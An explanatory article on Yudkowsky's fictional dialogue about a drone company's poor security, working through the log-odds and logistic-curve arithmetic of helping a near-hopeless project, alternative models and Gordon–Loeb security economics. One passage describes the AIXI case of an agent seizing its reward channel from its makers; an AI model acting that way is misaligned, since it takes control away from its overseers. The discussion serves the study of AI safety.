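# The logistic success curve argument about partially secure AI projects

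## The dialogue and the ideas it relies on

According to the logistic success curve argument, modest help for a project that needs to be secure but is bad at security is close to worthless, because the project's chance of success will still be close to zero even if the help multiplies it several times over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), put the argument forward in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue from 26 November 2017. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and that studies the risks of advanced AI.

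The dialogue is a sequel to MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, which Yudkowsky had published a day earlier. In the first dialogue, the same two characters discuss what makes a person good at computer security, and much of the sequel depends on a distinction they draw there. The sequel is about flying drones and never mentions an AI laboratory, but its readers applied it to AI laboratories almost immediately.

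### The story

Amber is a philanthropist who wants the Internet to be more reliable. Coral is a computer security professional. They meet at a conference hotel and talk about why secure software is so hard to write. Two days later Amber comes back with another question, which turns out to be about a company she has invested in.

The company has raised a hundred million dollars to build merchant drones that will fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling goods, and use machine learning to work out what prices to pay. Amber thinks the drones could do those countries a great deal of good. Mr. Topaz, who leads the project, has made real advances in drone technology, and people at his company feel that security can wait until a prototype works and a small pilot market is under way. When Amber suggested that somebody might fool the drones into handing over money, Topaz answered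 that of course the company wasn't going to program them to give money to just anyone.

Amber wants Coral to politely give Mr. Topaz a few tips, starting with the ones that take little effort, because he is worried about competitors and won't accept anything that slows him down. Coral doesn't believe this can work. Amber then suggests that the investors could press for a special adviser on robustness or pay for a safer rival project. Coral has little faith in either idea, mainly because Coral thinks the necessary skill is rare and hard to recognise. During this exchange, Amber pleads that even a partial improvement in the drones' chances would be worth a lot to the people who need them, and Coral replies with the passage about the logistic curve that gives the dialogue its title. At the end, Coral agrees to see Mr. Topaz anyway, with no hope of changing him.

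### Security mindset and ordinary paranoia

*The Security Mindset*, a March 2008 essay by the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier, did much to popularize the phrase "security mindset". Schneier describes opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card to fill in so that the company would mail some. His friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to any address he wrote on the card. He writes that good engineers think about how to make things work, while people with a security mindset think about how someone could make them fail. He attributes the poor security of voting machines, payment cards and medical devices to designers who were too busy making them work to consider how someone could make them fail.

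Schneier may not have coined the phrase. *Security Mindset*, a reference page by abramdemski on the forum LessWrong, describes him as an outspoken advocate but leaves open where the phrase came from.

Yudkowsky quotes the essay at length in the first dialogue and then splits its subject in two. He calls the easier half ordinary paranoia, the habit of imagining attacks on a system and blocking each one. Many programmers have it, and the ant farm is one of its more inventive examples. The harder half is about one's own reasoning. Someone with this skill sees a system's security as resting on a story about why the system is safe, looks for assumptions in the story that nobody has established, and redesigns the system so that the story depends on fewer of them. Coral allows that the full term covers both halves, but in the dialogues "security mindset" mostly means this second, deeper skill.

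Coral's main example is the file in which a computer keeps its users' passwords. An ordinary paranoid imagines a thief reading the file, and so moves it to a specially protected part of the disk. Amber suggests also encrypting it and hiding the key somewhere else, so that the thief would have to steal two things. Coral asks why she doesn't use seven keys hidden in seven places. Amber feels that this is silly but can't say why. Coral explains that the thefts are not independent events. A thief who already has the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, bypassing all the code meant to hide things, and will find the remaining keys the same way. Each extra hiding place also adds code, and the code that hides the fourth key may contain the bug that lets the thief in.

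Security mindset leads to a different design. If the computer can reconstruct a password, an attacker may be able to make it do so. But the computer only needs to check whether a typed password is correct, which doesn't require storing the password in a recoverable form. So the designer stores a one-way hash of the password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file gets only hashes, and can't log in by typing one.

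The designer still stops outsiders from reading the file, in case somebody has secretly broken the hash function. The designer also "salts" the hashes, mixing a random value into each password before hashing it, in case some users have chosen passwords that are easy to guess. These precautions are useful, but the system's security no longer depends on the assumption that nobody will ever read the disk.

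Yudkowsky claims only a little of this as his own. Coral says that security professionals already mean the deeper skill when they use Schneier's term, and that the new part is treating ordinary paranoia as a separate, intermediate level. abramdemski describes the contribution more generously, as the point that someone good at spotting flaws can keep finding and patching them forever without making the system secure. In this account, a secure system needs a positive argument for its security, with as few assumptions as possible, each of them very certain, and a conclusion that provides a worthwhile guarantee.

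Mr. Topaz, as Amber describes him, has neither skill. Coral calls people without even ordinary paranoia "happy innocents". They imagine how their system will work, and when asked to imagine it failing, they give odd answers, such as that their encryption might be too strong for a user who loses the password. Coral considers Mr. Topaz's remark about not programming the drones to give money away to be the same sort of answer.

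### Why readers took the drones for AI

In the first dialogue, Coral explains why security calls for a separate way of thinking even though ordinary testing gets rid of most bugs. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input. That is 8,000 bits, which gives 2^8000 possible inputs, or about 10^2400. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, that is only one input in 10^2300, and a computer receiving a billion random inputs every second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe. An intelligent attacker who understands the program searches for bad inputs instead of trying them at random, and may well find one.

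Amber concludes that the trouble lies in facing a clever enemy. Coral says this is almost right, but that the enemy matters less than the optimization, in which some process searches through the possibilities, selects for particular outcomes, and can reach states the designers never imagined.

Late in the second dialogue, Amber reports that Mr. Topaz respects computer security as a field but considers drones a different problem from operating systems. Coral answers that the same need for slow, cautious work, and for people with the unusual skill, might arise wherever somebody wants a complex system to stay robust under strong "external or internal optimization pressures". People trying to rob a drone are an external pressure. The danger can also exist without a thief, because internal pressure comes from a system that does a powerful search of its own, which is a fair description of advanced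 AI.

Yudkowsky had already worked through a case of this kind in *AI safety mindset*, using AIXI, a formal model of a general-purpose agent devised by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. AIXI chooses whatever actions will bring it the largest reward signal through its reward channel. Hutter pictured the agent's makers controlling that signal and using it to train the agent. Hutter's student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could collect more reward by seizing the channel from its makers. The agent's search for reward then leads to a plan that its makers had not thought of and would not like, without any attack or malfunction. MIRI as a whole was interested in Schneier's essay. Its *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* quotes the essay and lists a tendency to ask "How will this fail?" among the traits MIRI looks for in researchers.

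In the first dialogue, Yudkowsky drops the fiction for a while to discuss AI directly. He recalls a conversation about an AI system that improves itself while running overnight with nobody watching. The other person thought it unlikely that the system would gain power so quickly. Yudkowsky answered that the designer shouldn't have to guess. The system should measure its own improvement and, past a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer has checked what happened. As with the password file, the remedy is a design that doesn't depend on an assumption, in this case about speed rather than the disk. Yudkowsky says he was trying to apply the same method to the alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to work across many domains as people do. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including in situations they did not test.

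So readers were well prepared to see that the drones stood for AI. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, one reader was unsure what the piece meant for alignment. Another replied that all of it applies directly if one replaces the drone company with an "AGI research lab". A third referred to the AI safety community, apologised, and corrected it to the drone economy safety community, then invented a Mr. Beryl who can't interest anyone in his rotors until he builds a demonstration. Several others indicated in passing that AI was the real subject, with phrases such as "for actual computer security, not AGI".

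The dialogue's plot encourages readers to read it as being about AI projects. Mr. Topaz is tired of press stories about armies of evil drones, and Amber had some trouble persuading him that concern about security was not just more alarmism. He also fears that someone else will build merchant drones first and misuse them. If the company stands for an AI laboratory, Mr. Topaz is the head of an AI project and Amber is a well-wisher who hopes to make it somewhat safer from the outside. Coral's answer to Amber is then advice about where people who worry about AI should spend their effort.

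### Odds, log odds and the logistic curve

Coral's answer uses odds, which are the probability of success, p, divided by the probability of failure, 1 − p. A project with a 15% chance of success has odds of 15/85, which reduces to 3/17, or "3 to 17". The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which here is 3/(3 + 17) = 0.15. Coral puts failure first, and would give the same project's odds as 17:3.

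Odds are handy when something multiplies a project's prospects. Doubling 3 to 17 gives 6 to 17, and that is a probability of 6/23, about 26%. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns this kind of multiplication into addition. The result is the log odds, and with logarithms to base 2 its unit is the bit, which is one doubling of the odds. Even odds are 0 bits. Odds of 3 to 17 are about −2.5 bits, and each doubling adds exactly one bit, wherever the project started. In percentage points the steps are not equal at all:

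| Doublings | Odds of success | Log odds (bits) | Probability | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 17 | −2.5 | 15% | |
| 1 | 6 to 17 | −1.5 | 26% | 11 points |
| 2 | 12 to 17 | −0.5 | 41% | 15 points |
| 3 | 24 to 17 | +0.5 | 59% | 17 points |
| 4 | 48 to 17 | +1.5 | 74% | 15 points |
| 5 | 96 to 17 | +2.5 | 85% | 11 points |

The gains are largest around even odds and shrink towards either end. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a tutorial on weighing evidence, uses the scale to measure belief in a hypothesis. Each piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false adds one bit. Starting from even odds, five such pieces raise the probability from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%, with each step smaller than the one before. The probability never reaches 100%, because certainty is infinitely many bits away, as is impossibility in the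 other direction.

The logistic curve is the graph that connects the two scales. Write x for the log odds, this time with natural logarithms, so that x = ln(p/(1 − p)). Raising e to both sides gives e^x = p/(1 − p), and solving for p gives

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

For odds of 3 to 17, x is about −1.73 and e^(−x) is 17/3, so p = 1/(1 + 17/3) = 3/20, which is the 15% in the example. One bit is a step of ln 2, or about 0.69, along the x axis. The graph is shaped like a stretched S. It is almost flat just above 0% on the left, climbs steeply through 50% at x = 0, and flattens just below 100% on the right.

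Far enough to the left on the curve, doubling the odds barely changes the probability. In Arbital's example, a hypothesis starts at −30 bits, or roughly one chance in a billion, and 5 bits of evidence raise it to −25 bits. It becomes 32 times as likely, but its probability is still only about one in 34 million. The same 5 bits took the project in the table from 15% to 85%. Coral places Mr. Topaz at the bottom of the curve, where the probability is so close to zero that multiplying the odds several times leaves it close to zero.

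## The argument and its arithmetic

### The exchange

Just before the logistic curve comes up, Coral tells Amber that her company probably has the wrong person in charge and that nobody can fix this. Amber begs Coral not to give up. She says that even if things are as bad as Coral thinks, raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be worth a great deal in expectation to the people who need merchant drones.

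In MIRI's text, Coral answers that people sometimes have to triage their efforts and abandon what they can't save. Coral explains that success probabilities often follow a logistic curve, and "the distances are measured in multiplicative odds, not additive percentage points." Amber therefore can't assume that working harder will add ten percentage points. Coral suggests that the odds of failure against success are more like 1,000,000:1. If Coral and Amber are very polite, avoid offending Mr. Topaz's sense of his own status, and manage to explain a few tips, they might multiply his chances by five and bring the odds to 200,000:1. Coral says this is a move from 0.0% to 0.0% in percentages. If a project's fundamentals implied a 15% chance, it would be on a better part of the curve, where it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

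By Coral's figures, if a million companies were run the way Mr. Topaz runs his, about one of them would build secure drones. If Coral gave all of them the tips, about five would.

Mr. Topaz's chance rises fivefold, from 0.0001% to 0.0005%, but Coral rounds to one decimal place and gets 0.0% both times. The same would happen for any project that starts below about one in ten thousand, so the exact figure of a million to one doesn't matter much. Coral doesn't offer it as a measurement anyway. A little earlier, Coral rates robust software from Mr. Topaz as only slightly more probable than the Moon turning into goat cheese, which would make the odds much longer than a million to one.

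Coral later applies the same reasoning to a loss. If Mr. Topaz thinks a competitor is close behind and rushes his drones to market, his chance of making them secure might fall by a factor of ten, but it would round to 0.0% both before and after. Neither good advice nor haste would much change the chance of success for a project this badly placed.

### The premises

Coral's reply is only a few sentences long and leaves some steps unstated. Written out, the argument has five premises:

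1. Success is all-or-nothing. The project either produces secure drones or fails, and nothing in between has any value.
2. The probability of success is logistic in the project's competence at security. Equal steps in competence add equal amounts to the log odds, so each step multiplies the odds by the same factor.
3. This project is at the bottom of the curve.
4. The available help multiplies the odds by a small factor, such as five.
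5. The people who would give the help have better uses for their effort.

Coral's conclusion that the tips will barely change Mr. Topaz's chance of success depends mainly on his being at the bottom of the curve and on the help being a small multiplier. The full S shape hardly matters here. A tiny probability is almost equal to the odds (one in 1,000,001 as against one to 1,000,000), so any rule by which help multiplies a small chance gives Coral's answer. The logistic premise matters more for the contrast with the 15% project. It also gives Coral a reason to expect help to multiply the odds rather than add the flat ten points Amber hopes for.

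Coral's claim that the tips are worth almost nothing also depends on the assumption that success is all-or-nothing. If the tips leave the drones insecure but make them harder to rob, customers lose less money, so the tips do some good even though the chance of full security hasn't changed.

The two dialogues give mixed support to this premise. In the first, on MIRI's site, Coral says the game is "short on consolation prizes" and that a system meant to resist major governments has to be really secure. But soon afterwards Coral says that security mindset gives the system a chance of taking longer than 24 hours to break, and time to break is a matter of degree.

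In the second dialogue, Coral asks whether the drones carry only a limited share of the company's cash, whether the company could reimburse every customer for a day's losses, and whether daily checks against paper receipts would expose a problem before it was too late. Amber says no to all three. With those safeguards, a theft might have meant one bad day for the company instead of the years of damage to the market that she fears. So Coral can see value in partial security, at least for a company that has prepared for failure, which Mr. Topaz's company hasn't.

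The advice to give up on Mr. Topaz also depends on having something better to do. Suppose secure drones would be worth a billion dollars to the countries that need them. Amber's ten percentage points would then be worth $100 million in expectation, and Coral's tips would be worth $4,000. A $4,000 return would justify an afternoon of an expert's time but not several months, though with larger stakes the tips could be worth several months too. Coral more or less accepts this at the end of MIRI's dialogue, where she agrees to see Mr. Topaz because trying is easy and, as a character in a dialogue, she has low opportunity costs. Amber's investors have other uses for their money and might reasonably decide differently.

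### The slope of the curve

The value of a small improvement depends on how steep the curve is where the project sits. Calculus gives the steepness exactly. With x for the log odds in natural logarithms, the curve is p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and its derivative is

dp/dx = e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x))².

This is a product of two familiar quantities. The first, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is p itself. The second, e^(−x)/(1 + e^(−x)), is 1 − p. Therefore

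dp/dx = p(1 − p).

The slope is largest at even odds, where it is 0.25. At one in a million it is about 0.000001, which is 250,000 times smaller. If advice improves a project's odds by a tenth, x rises by about 0.095. A project at 50% then gains 0.25 × 0.095, or about 2.4 percentage points, while Mr. Topaz, at one in a million, gains about one chance in ten million.

In *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, a blog post about the probability of human extinction, Howes (2020) points out that nearly all the visible movement on the graph happens between x = −5 and x = 5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.7% and 99.3%. Mr. Topaz starts at about −13.8, and Coral's tips would bring him to about −12.2. On an ordinary plot of the curve, both points would appear to lie on the horizontal axis.

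The slope formula is accurate only for small steps, and a fivefold gain in the odds is a large one, about 1.6 in x. For that it is better to multiply the odds by five and convert back. The new odds are 5p/(1 − p), so the new probability is 5p/(1 + 4p), and the gain works out as

4p(1 − p)/(1 + 4p).

The slope p(1 − p) is still there, with a correction for the size of the step. For projects starting in different places, the same fivefold improvement does the following:

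| Starting probability | Slope p(1 − p) | Odds of success, before and after | New probability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 1 to 1,000,000, then 1 to 200,000 | 5 in a million | 4 in a million |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 1 to 999, then 5 to 999 | 0.5% | 0.4 points |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 1 to 99, then 5 to 99 | 4.8% | 3.8 points |
| 15% | 0.1275 | 3 to 17, then 15 to 17 | 46.9% | 31.9 points |
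| 50% | 0.25 | 1 to 1, then 5 to 1 | 83.3% | 33.3 points |

The arithmetic strongly supports Coral's contrast. When the odds of success improve fivefold, a project at 15% gains about 80,000 times as much probability as Mr. Topaz does. It also gains nearly as much as a project at 50%, although the curve is only half as steep at 15%, because the improvement takes it through the steep middle of the curve while the project at 50% soon reaches the flatter top. A project at about 31% gains the most, rising to about 69%.

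The row for 1% makes the argument harder to apply widely. People would ordinarily call a project with a 1% chance of success hopeless, yet good advice could raise that chance by almost four percentage points. "Near zero" has to mean much less than 1% for Coral's 0.0% to appear.

### What Amber's ten points would take

Amber wants Mr. Topaz to have a 10% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 9, but he starts at 1 to 1,000,000. Reaching her target would require multiplying his odds by 1,000,000/9, or about 111,000. That is almost 17 bits, and the tips increase his odds by a little over two. If each further round of advice worked as well as the first, he would have about a 7% chance after seven rounds and 28% after eight.

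Amber is right that ten points would be very valuable, but she badly underestimates how hard they would be to gain. She grants that things may be as bad as Coral says, but if they are, the improvement she asks for is out of reach.

Coral is also a little imprecise about the better project. Going from 15% to 30% means multiplying the odds by about 2.4, which a fivefold improvement would more than cover. Going from 15% to 80% means multiplying them by about 23, which would take much more help. Even that much help would raise Mr. Topaz's chance to only about 23 in a million.

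A few polite tips can't produce a factor of 111,000, but a bigger change to a drone project conceivably could, such as putting a different person in charge. Coral thinks the countries will need drones from a project that Mr. Topaz doesn't lead. The premise that the multiplier is small therefore covers only advice that Mr. Topaz will tolerate and that doesn't slow him down.

Coral supports it by calling the result one way to look at the "law of continued failure", a phrase from Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay about people who put off work on AI alignment until there is a clearer sign of danger. Yudkowsky's example is a country that uses a nine-digit number as the password for everyone's bank accounts and credit applications. He argues that such a country won't fix the problem after a leak of a hundred million passwords, because a country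 able to respond well to the leak would have been able to avoid the mistake. People who are making many mistakes at once don't start doing everything correctly because of one prod. If Mr. Topaz is like that, a few tips will correct only a few of his mistakes, and the drones will still be insecure.

### From Mr. Topaz to a partly competent project

All of these numbers depend on the million-to-one figure, which Coral gives only for Mr. Topaz. As Amber describes him, he is an extreme case of a leader ill-suited to security. He seems to lack even ordinary paranoia, and he reacts badly to the suggestion that something might go wrong. Coral hasn't met him and allows that Amber may have misrepresented him.

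Many projects are partly competent, which makes them better than the one in Coral's example. They have some security skill, such as ordinary paranoia or a few specialists, and their managers might pay for an outside review, but their leaders lack a security mindset. Applying the logistic curve to these projects goes beyond Coral's example.

Coral has a low opinion of partially secure projects. Before mentioning the drones, Amber asks about building a very novel system that must stay robust under pressure. Coral says that ordinary paranoia "absolutely would not do it", and that one adviser with security mindset wouldn't be enough either. For a secure operating system, she wants three experienced professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a cofounder. She considers a project that difficult "totally, irretrievably doomed" unless someone with full security mindset leads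 it from the start. In the first dialogue, she says that people without security mindset always fail at security if the system is at all complex.

Coral uses strong words but gives only two probabilities, one in a million for Mr. Topaz and 15% for a hypothetical project that Coral doesn't describe. The odds of success are about 176,000 times higher in the second case. Coral does imply that a partly competent project has a better chance than Mr. Topaz's. Coral says the company at first sounded like merely a "hopeless case" of misplaced priorities, but after learning that its leader lacks even ordinary paranoia, Coral decides that "hopeless" would be an understatement. Coral doesn't say whether the difference is a factor of two or of ten thousand.

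Whether the argument works depends on the size of that difference. If a partly competent project has one chance in 100,000, a fivefold improvement adds four in 100,000, and Coral's conclusion holds. If it has one chance in a thousand, the same improvement adds 0.4 percentage points. That gain is still small, but it is about a thousand times what Mr. Topaz would gain, and with enough at stake it might be worth a year of someone's work.

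The multiplier might differ too. Coral gives the factor of five while describing how hard it would be to tell Mr. Topaz anything. In the first dialogue, Coral says ordinary paranoids should be asked to learn the standard deeper ideas, have a professional check their reasoning, and then actually listen. A project that did this could get much more out of its advice than Mr. Topaz would. Coral would probably reply that listening is the hard part. In the second dialogue, Coral expects the person in charge to bargain with an adviser whose warnings are unwelcome, and the adviser to run out of influence before the system is secure.

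A partly competent project's prospects also depend on how new its system is. Coral thinks a smart ordinary paranoid building a very simple Internet-connected system could look up the usual defences, use software that professionals have already checked, and "not do too horribly". Coral's verdict of doom applies to systems so new that there are no established practices to copy.

Despite the law of continued failure, Yudkowsky allows that hope is warranted for a system that already does most of the important things right and fails in only one or two steps. Mr. Topaz is plainly not in that position. A partly competent project may or may not be, because its lack of security mindset could count as one missing step or as the source of a hundred separate mistakes.

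Anyone who wants to extend the argument to a partly competent project therefore has to show separately that the project is low enough on the curve. If help multiplies the odds of success by five, and a gain of less than one percentage point counts as negligible, the project has to start with a chance of success below about 0.25%, or odds of roughly 400 to 1 against. Coral's word "doomed" could mean a chance that low, but it could also mean 2%, in which case the same help would add more than seven points.

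## Why the chance of success might follow an S-shaped curve

In MIRI's dialogue, Coral says that success probabilities often follow a logistic curve, but she doesn't say why. Any probability plotted against its own log odds gives a logistic curve, so the claim is informative only if the horizontal axis measures something else, such as hours of advice, dollars spent or mistakes corrected. The claim then needs an explanation of why each additional unit of help multiplies the odds by the same factor.

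Several models come close to producing a logistic curve, but they can differ enormously when the chance of success is around one in a million, where Coral's argument relies on them. Halving a project's mistakes there might double its chance of success or multiply it by a thousand, depending on the model.

### A quality threshold

A short derivation of the curve appeared on LessWrong in 2022, in a discussion where Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had endorsed log odds as a measure of progress. It assumes that solving alignment takes research above a certain quality, that the quality of the research is uncertain and follows a logistic distribution, and that extra work moves the whole distribution upwards. Each unit the distribution moves then adds the same amount to the log odds of success, wherever the threshold is.

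To see this, write q for the typical quality, T for the threshold and s for the spread of the distribution. The chance that the actual quality exceeds T is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(q − T)/s)).

This is the logistic curve, with (q − T)/s as the log odds. Raising q by one unit adds 1/s to the log odds.

The S-shape comes from the bell-shaped distribution of quality. When typical quality is far below the threshold, only the extreme upper tail succeeds, and a small improvement moves very little more of the distribution past the threshold. Improvements help most when typical quality is near the threshold, because that is where most of the distribution crosses it. After that, further improvements help less because only the lower tail is still below the threshold.

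The logistic distribution is just one bell shape among many, though, and nothing about the threshold favours it. The usual choice for a quantity that many small independent influences add up to is the normal distribution. On a graph the two look much alike, but the logistic has thicker tails. A project with one chance in a million is 7.6 standard deviations below the threshold if the noise is logistic, and only 4.75 if it is normal. As the project improves, its chance grows at very different rates:

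| Improvement in quality | Chance with logistic noise | Chance with normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| 1 standard deviation | 6 in a million | 87 in a million |
| 2 standard deviations | 38 in a million | 0.29% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.02% | 4.0% |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.14% | 23% |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.86% | 60% |

The first standard deviation of improvement multiplies the chance of success by about 6 if the noise is logistic and by nearly 90 if it is normal. Coral would still write 0.0% for both results, so a single modest improvement doesn't change her conclusion. But reaching Amber's target of 10% takes about 3.5 standard deviations with normal noise and 6.4 with logistic noise. If the noise is normal, Mr. Topaz's project is much less hopeless than Coral's arithmetic implies, at least for someone willing to keep helping.

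It would be hard to find out whether the noise is logistic or normal. If the project with a 15% chance improves by one standard deviation, its chance rises to 52% with logistic noise and 49% with normal noise, a difference too small to detect in any realistic sample of drone companies. The two models' predictions differ much only for projects that almost always fail, where there are hardly any successes to count.

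Under some other distributions, improving a project that is far below the threshold helps less than it does under Coral's. The Cauchy distribution has tails so thick that it has no standard deviation, so the unit here is the distance from its median to its upper quartile. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of success would be about 318,000 units below the threshold, and an improvement of one unit would multiply its chance by 1.000003. Success would depend almost entirely on a freak result, which help would make practically no more likely.

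The model also shows that a project with a tiny chance of success isn't necessarily far from succeeding. For example, a student's exam scores might be normally distributed around 50 marks with a standard deviation of 2. If the pass mark is 60, the student has less than one chance in a million of passing, but tuition worth ten marks would raise that chance to one half. You can't tell from the probability alone whether ten marks is a lot to ask, because that depends on the student and the tutor. Similarly, Coral's million to one could describe a project that is hopelessly bad or one that is moderately bad in a very predictable way.

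### Counting fatal flaws

A threshold of overall quality is an odd fit for computer security, where one overlooked mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent system. A different model counts mistakes. It is only an illustration, and Coral doesn't propose it. Suppose that a project succeeds if its finished system contains no fatal flaw, and that flaws arise independently of one another, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution with mean m. The chance of having none is then

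p = e^(−m).

For a chance of one in a million, m has to be 13.8, which is surprisingly few mistakes for such long odds. To improve the chance fivefold, Coral's tips have to lower m by ln 5, or about 1.6. That means preventing roughly one fatal flaw in every eight or nine, which a few tips might do.

Suppose instead that the help halves the expected number of flaws. The project goes from 13.8 flaws to 6.9, and its chance of success rises from one in a million to 0.1%, a thousandfold gain. Halving again leaves 3.5 flaws and a 3.2% chance of success, and a third halving leaves 1.7 flaws and a 17.8% chance. By comparison, three fivefold improvements in the odds would raise the same project's chance from one in a million to only 125 in a million.

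This chance also follows an S-shaped curve, called the Gompertz curve, when plotted against the number of halvings. It is steepest at about 37%, compared with 50% for the logistic curve, and it rises from the bottom much faster. Coral could therefore be right that the graph is S-shaped but badly wrong about how long a project's chance of success stays near zero.

Much depends on whether halving the flaws is a modest improvement. It probably isn't if a reviewer has to find them one by one. Seven fatal flaws is a lot to find, the later ones will tend to be harder than the earlier ones, and the reviewer can't tell how many remain. Other measures remove a share of the flaws however many there are, such as writing the software in a language that rules out a class of memory errors, or dropping half of the features. These measures are familiar and don't require genius, but somebody has to agree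 to them, and Mr. Topaz won't accept anything that slows him down. Halving the flaws would be an ambitious goal for him, but perhaps a reasonable one for a partly competent project whose managers were willing to accept the trade-offs.

Help can also add flaws. In the first dialogue, each extra hiding place for keys needed new code, which could have flaws of its own. A project that responds to advice by adding defences might end up with a larger m than it started with.

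The assumption that flaws arise independently is doubtful, too. Coral traces Mr. Topaz's mistakes to the way he thinks, and a shared cause makes flaws cluster, with some projects having dozens and others very few. To see how much this matters, suppose that m varies from project to project, or that an observer doesn't know it, and that it follows an exponential distribution with average M. Averaging e^(−m) over that distribution gives

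p = 1/(1 + M).

The odds of success are now exactly 1 to M, where M is the average number of flaws. Halving M doubles the odds, whatever the starting point, so each halving adds one bit to the log odds. This gives exactly Coral's logistic curve, with the logarithm of M on the horizontal axis.

However, when flaws cluster in this way, an average of 13.8 gives a 7% chance of success, because many projects have far fewer flaws than the average. A one-in-a-million chance would require an average of about a million fatal flaws. The version of the model that produces Coral's curve therefore makes it very hard for a project to have odds as low as those she gives Mr. Topaz. The other version gives him those odds with a believable number of mistakes, but it also lets him improve them much faster than she allows.

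### What security economists assume

Economists have been asking a related question since Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, modelled how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. In their model the information has a vulnerability v, which is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more. Spending z dollars lowers that probability to S(z, v), the breach function. The firm loses L if the breach happens (with the chance of an attack already counted in L), so the net benefit of spending is

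(v − S(z, v))L − z.

Gordon and Loeb place three conditions on the breach function. Information that is completely safe stays safe, spending nothing changes nothing, and more spending always lowers the chance of a breach but at a decreasing rate. They then study two families of functions that meet the conditions:

- S = v/(az + 1)^b
- S = v^(az + 1)

Here a and b measure how productive the spending is. Since v is a chance of failure, Mr. Topaz has a v of 0.999999.

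The power function, v^(az + 1), reproduces Coral's numbers without any S-shape. If az is 4, the chance of a breach becomes 0.999999^5, or about 0.999995, so the chance of success rises from one to five in a million. A second round of the same help would raise it to only 9 in a million, compared with 25 in a million on the logistic curve, and the power function's returns never increase. While the chance of success is near zero, each dollar adds almost the same tiny amount of probability. Amber is therefore right, on this model, to think in additive percentage points, but her ten points would require az to be about 105,000.

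Gordon and Loeb illustrate their model with the parameter a set to 0.00001 per dollar. At that value, Coral's tips would correspond to $400,000 of security spending. If Mr. Topaz's company spent all of its $100 million on security, it would have a 0.1% chance of success.

In the other family, with b at 1 and az again at 4, the chance of a breach falls to a fifth of what it was, so the same project's chance of success rises from one in a million to 80%. (The productivity a needn't be equal in the two families, so this compares shapes rather than real costs.) This curve has no flat bottom, and the first dollars help most. Gordon and Loeb chose this family for its simple form, and both families satisfy all of their conditions, so the conditions alone don't determine whether a very insecure project is worth helping.

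The best amount to spend also differs between the two. With the first family, the firm should spend nothing on information that is already safe enough, and beyond that point it should spend more as vulnerability rises. With the power function, it should spend nothing when vulnerability is very low or very high. In Gordon and Loeb's example, with $400,000 at stake, spending is worthwhile only for vulnerabilities between about 0.1 and 0.7. They explain the upper limit by saying that some information leaks through too many channels, as when a firm is trying to sell one of its business units and much of the industry already knows. Even mild secrecy would then require watching every employee and business contact, which would cost too much.

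This is the closest the economic literature comes to Coral's advice about triage, and it also depends on how much is at stake. Under the power function, spending is worthwhile only if aL × (−v ln v) is greater than 1. With the same value of a, a firm with a vulnerability of 37% should start spending once it has about $272,000 to lose. At Mr. Topaz's vulnerability, the figure is $100 billion. That is a huge sum for a drone company, but perhaps not compared with some of the harms people fear from badly built AI. Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude catastrophic losses from their model, reasoning that decision makers facing such losses would no longer care only about expected values.

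### The 1/e rule and the replies to it

The model's best-known result is that, for both families, the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it expects without extra protection. For the power function, this limit follows from setting the saving from the last dollar equal to one dollar and solving for z. The best spending is then a fraction (ln k)/k of the expected loss vL, where k is the quantity aL × (−v ln v) above. That fraction is largest when k = e, where it equals 1/e.

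*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) applies the rule to every breach function whose logarithm is convex in spending, meaning that each further dollar lowers the logarithm by no more than the one before. Such functions arise, for example, when a firm can buy protections that work independently, each multiplying the chance of a breach by some factor below one. A sensible firm first buys the protections that reduce risk most for their price, so returns diminish from the beginning. Lelarge lets the firm buy fractions of a protection to simplify the mathematics.

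Coral has to assume that security measures combine differently from those on Lelarge's menu. Lelarge's protections are layers, and an attacker must get through all of them, so each extra layer multiplies the chance of a breach by a factor below one, and returns fall as layers are added. The fatal flaws in the previous model are holes, and an attacker needs only one of them, so closing a hole multiplies the chance of success. Returns then rise as holes are closed, since closing one of fourteen achieves little while the other thirteen are open. Coral's case for a flat bottom to the curve is strongest if an insecure project's main problem is holes.

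Real systems have both. The power function v^(az + 1) is exactly the chance of getting through az + 1 independent layers, each as weak as the original system. But similar layers tend to fail together, as with Coral's seven hidden keys, so adding more of them helps Mr. Topaz even less than the power function predicts.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 1/e rule held for every function meeting their conditions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* showed that it doesn't, using a family of functions in which a finite sum buys complete security. For some of these functions, it is worth spending almost 50% of the expected loss. When Willemson dropped the technical requirement that the second derivative be continuous, the figure rose to nearly 100%. He also remarked that there is no reason to think either of Gordon and Loeb's original families describes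 any real case.

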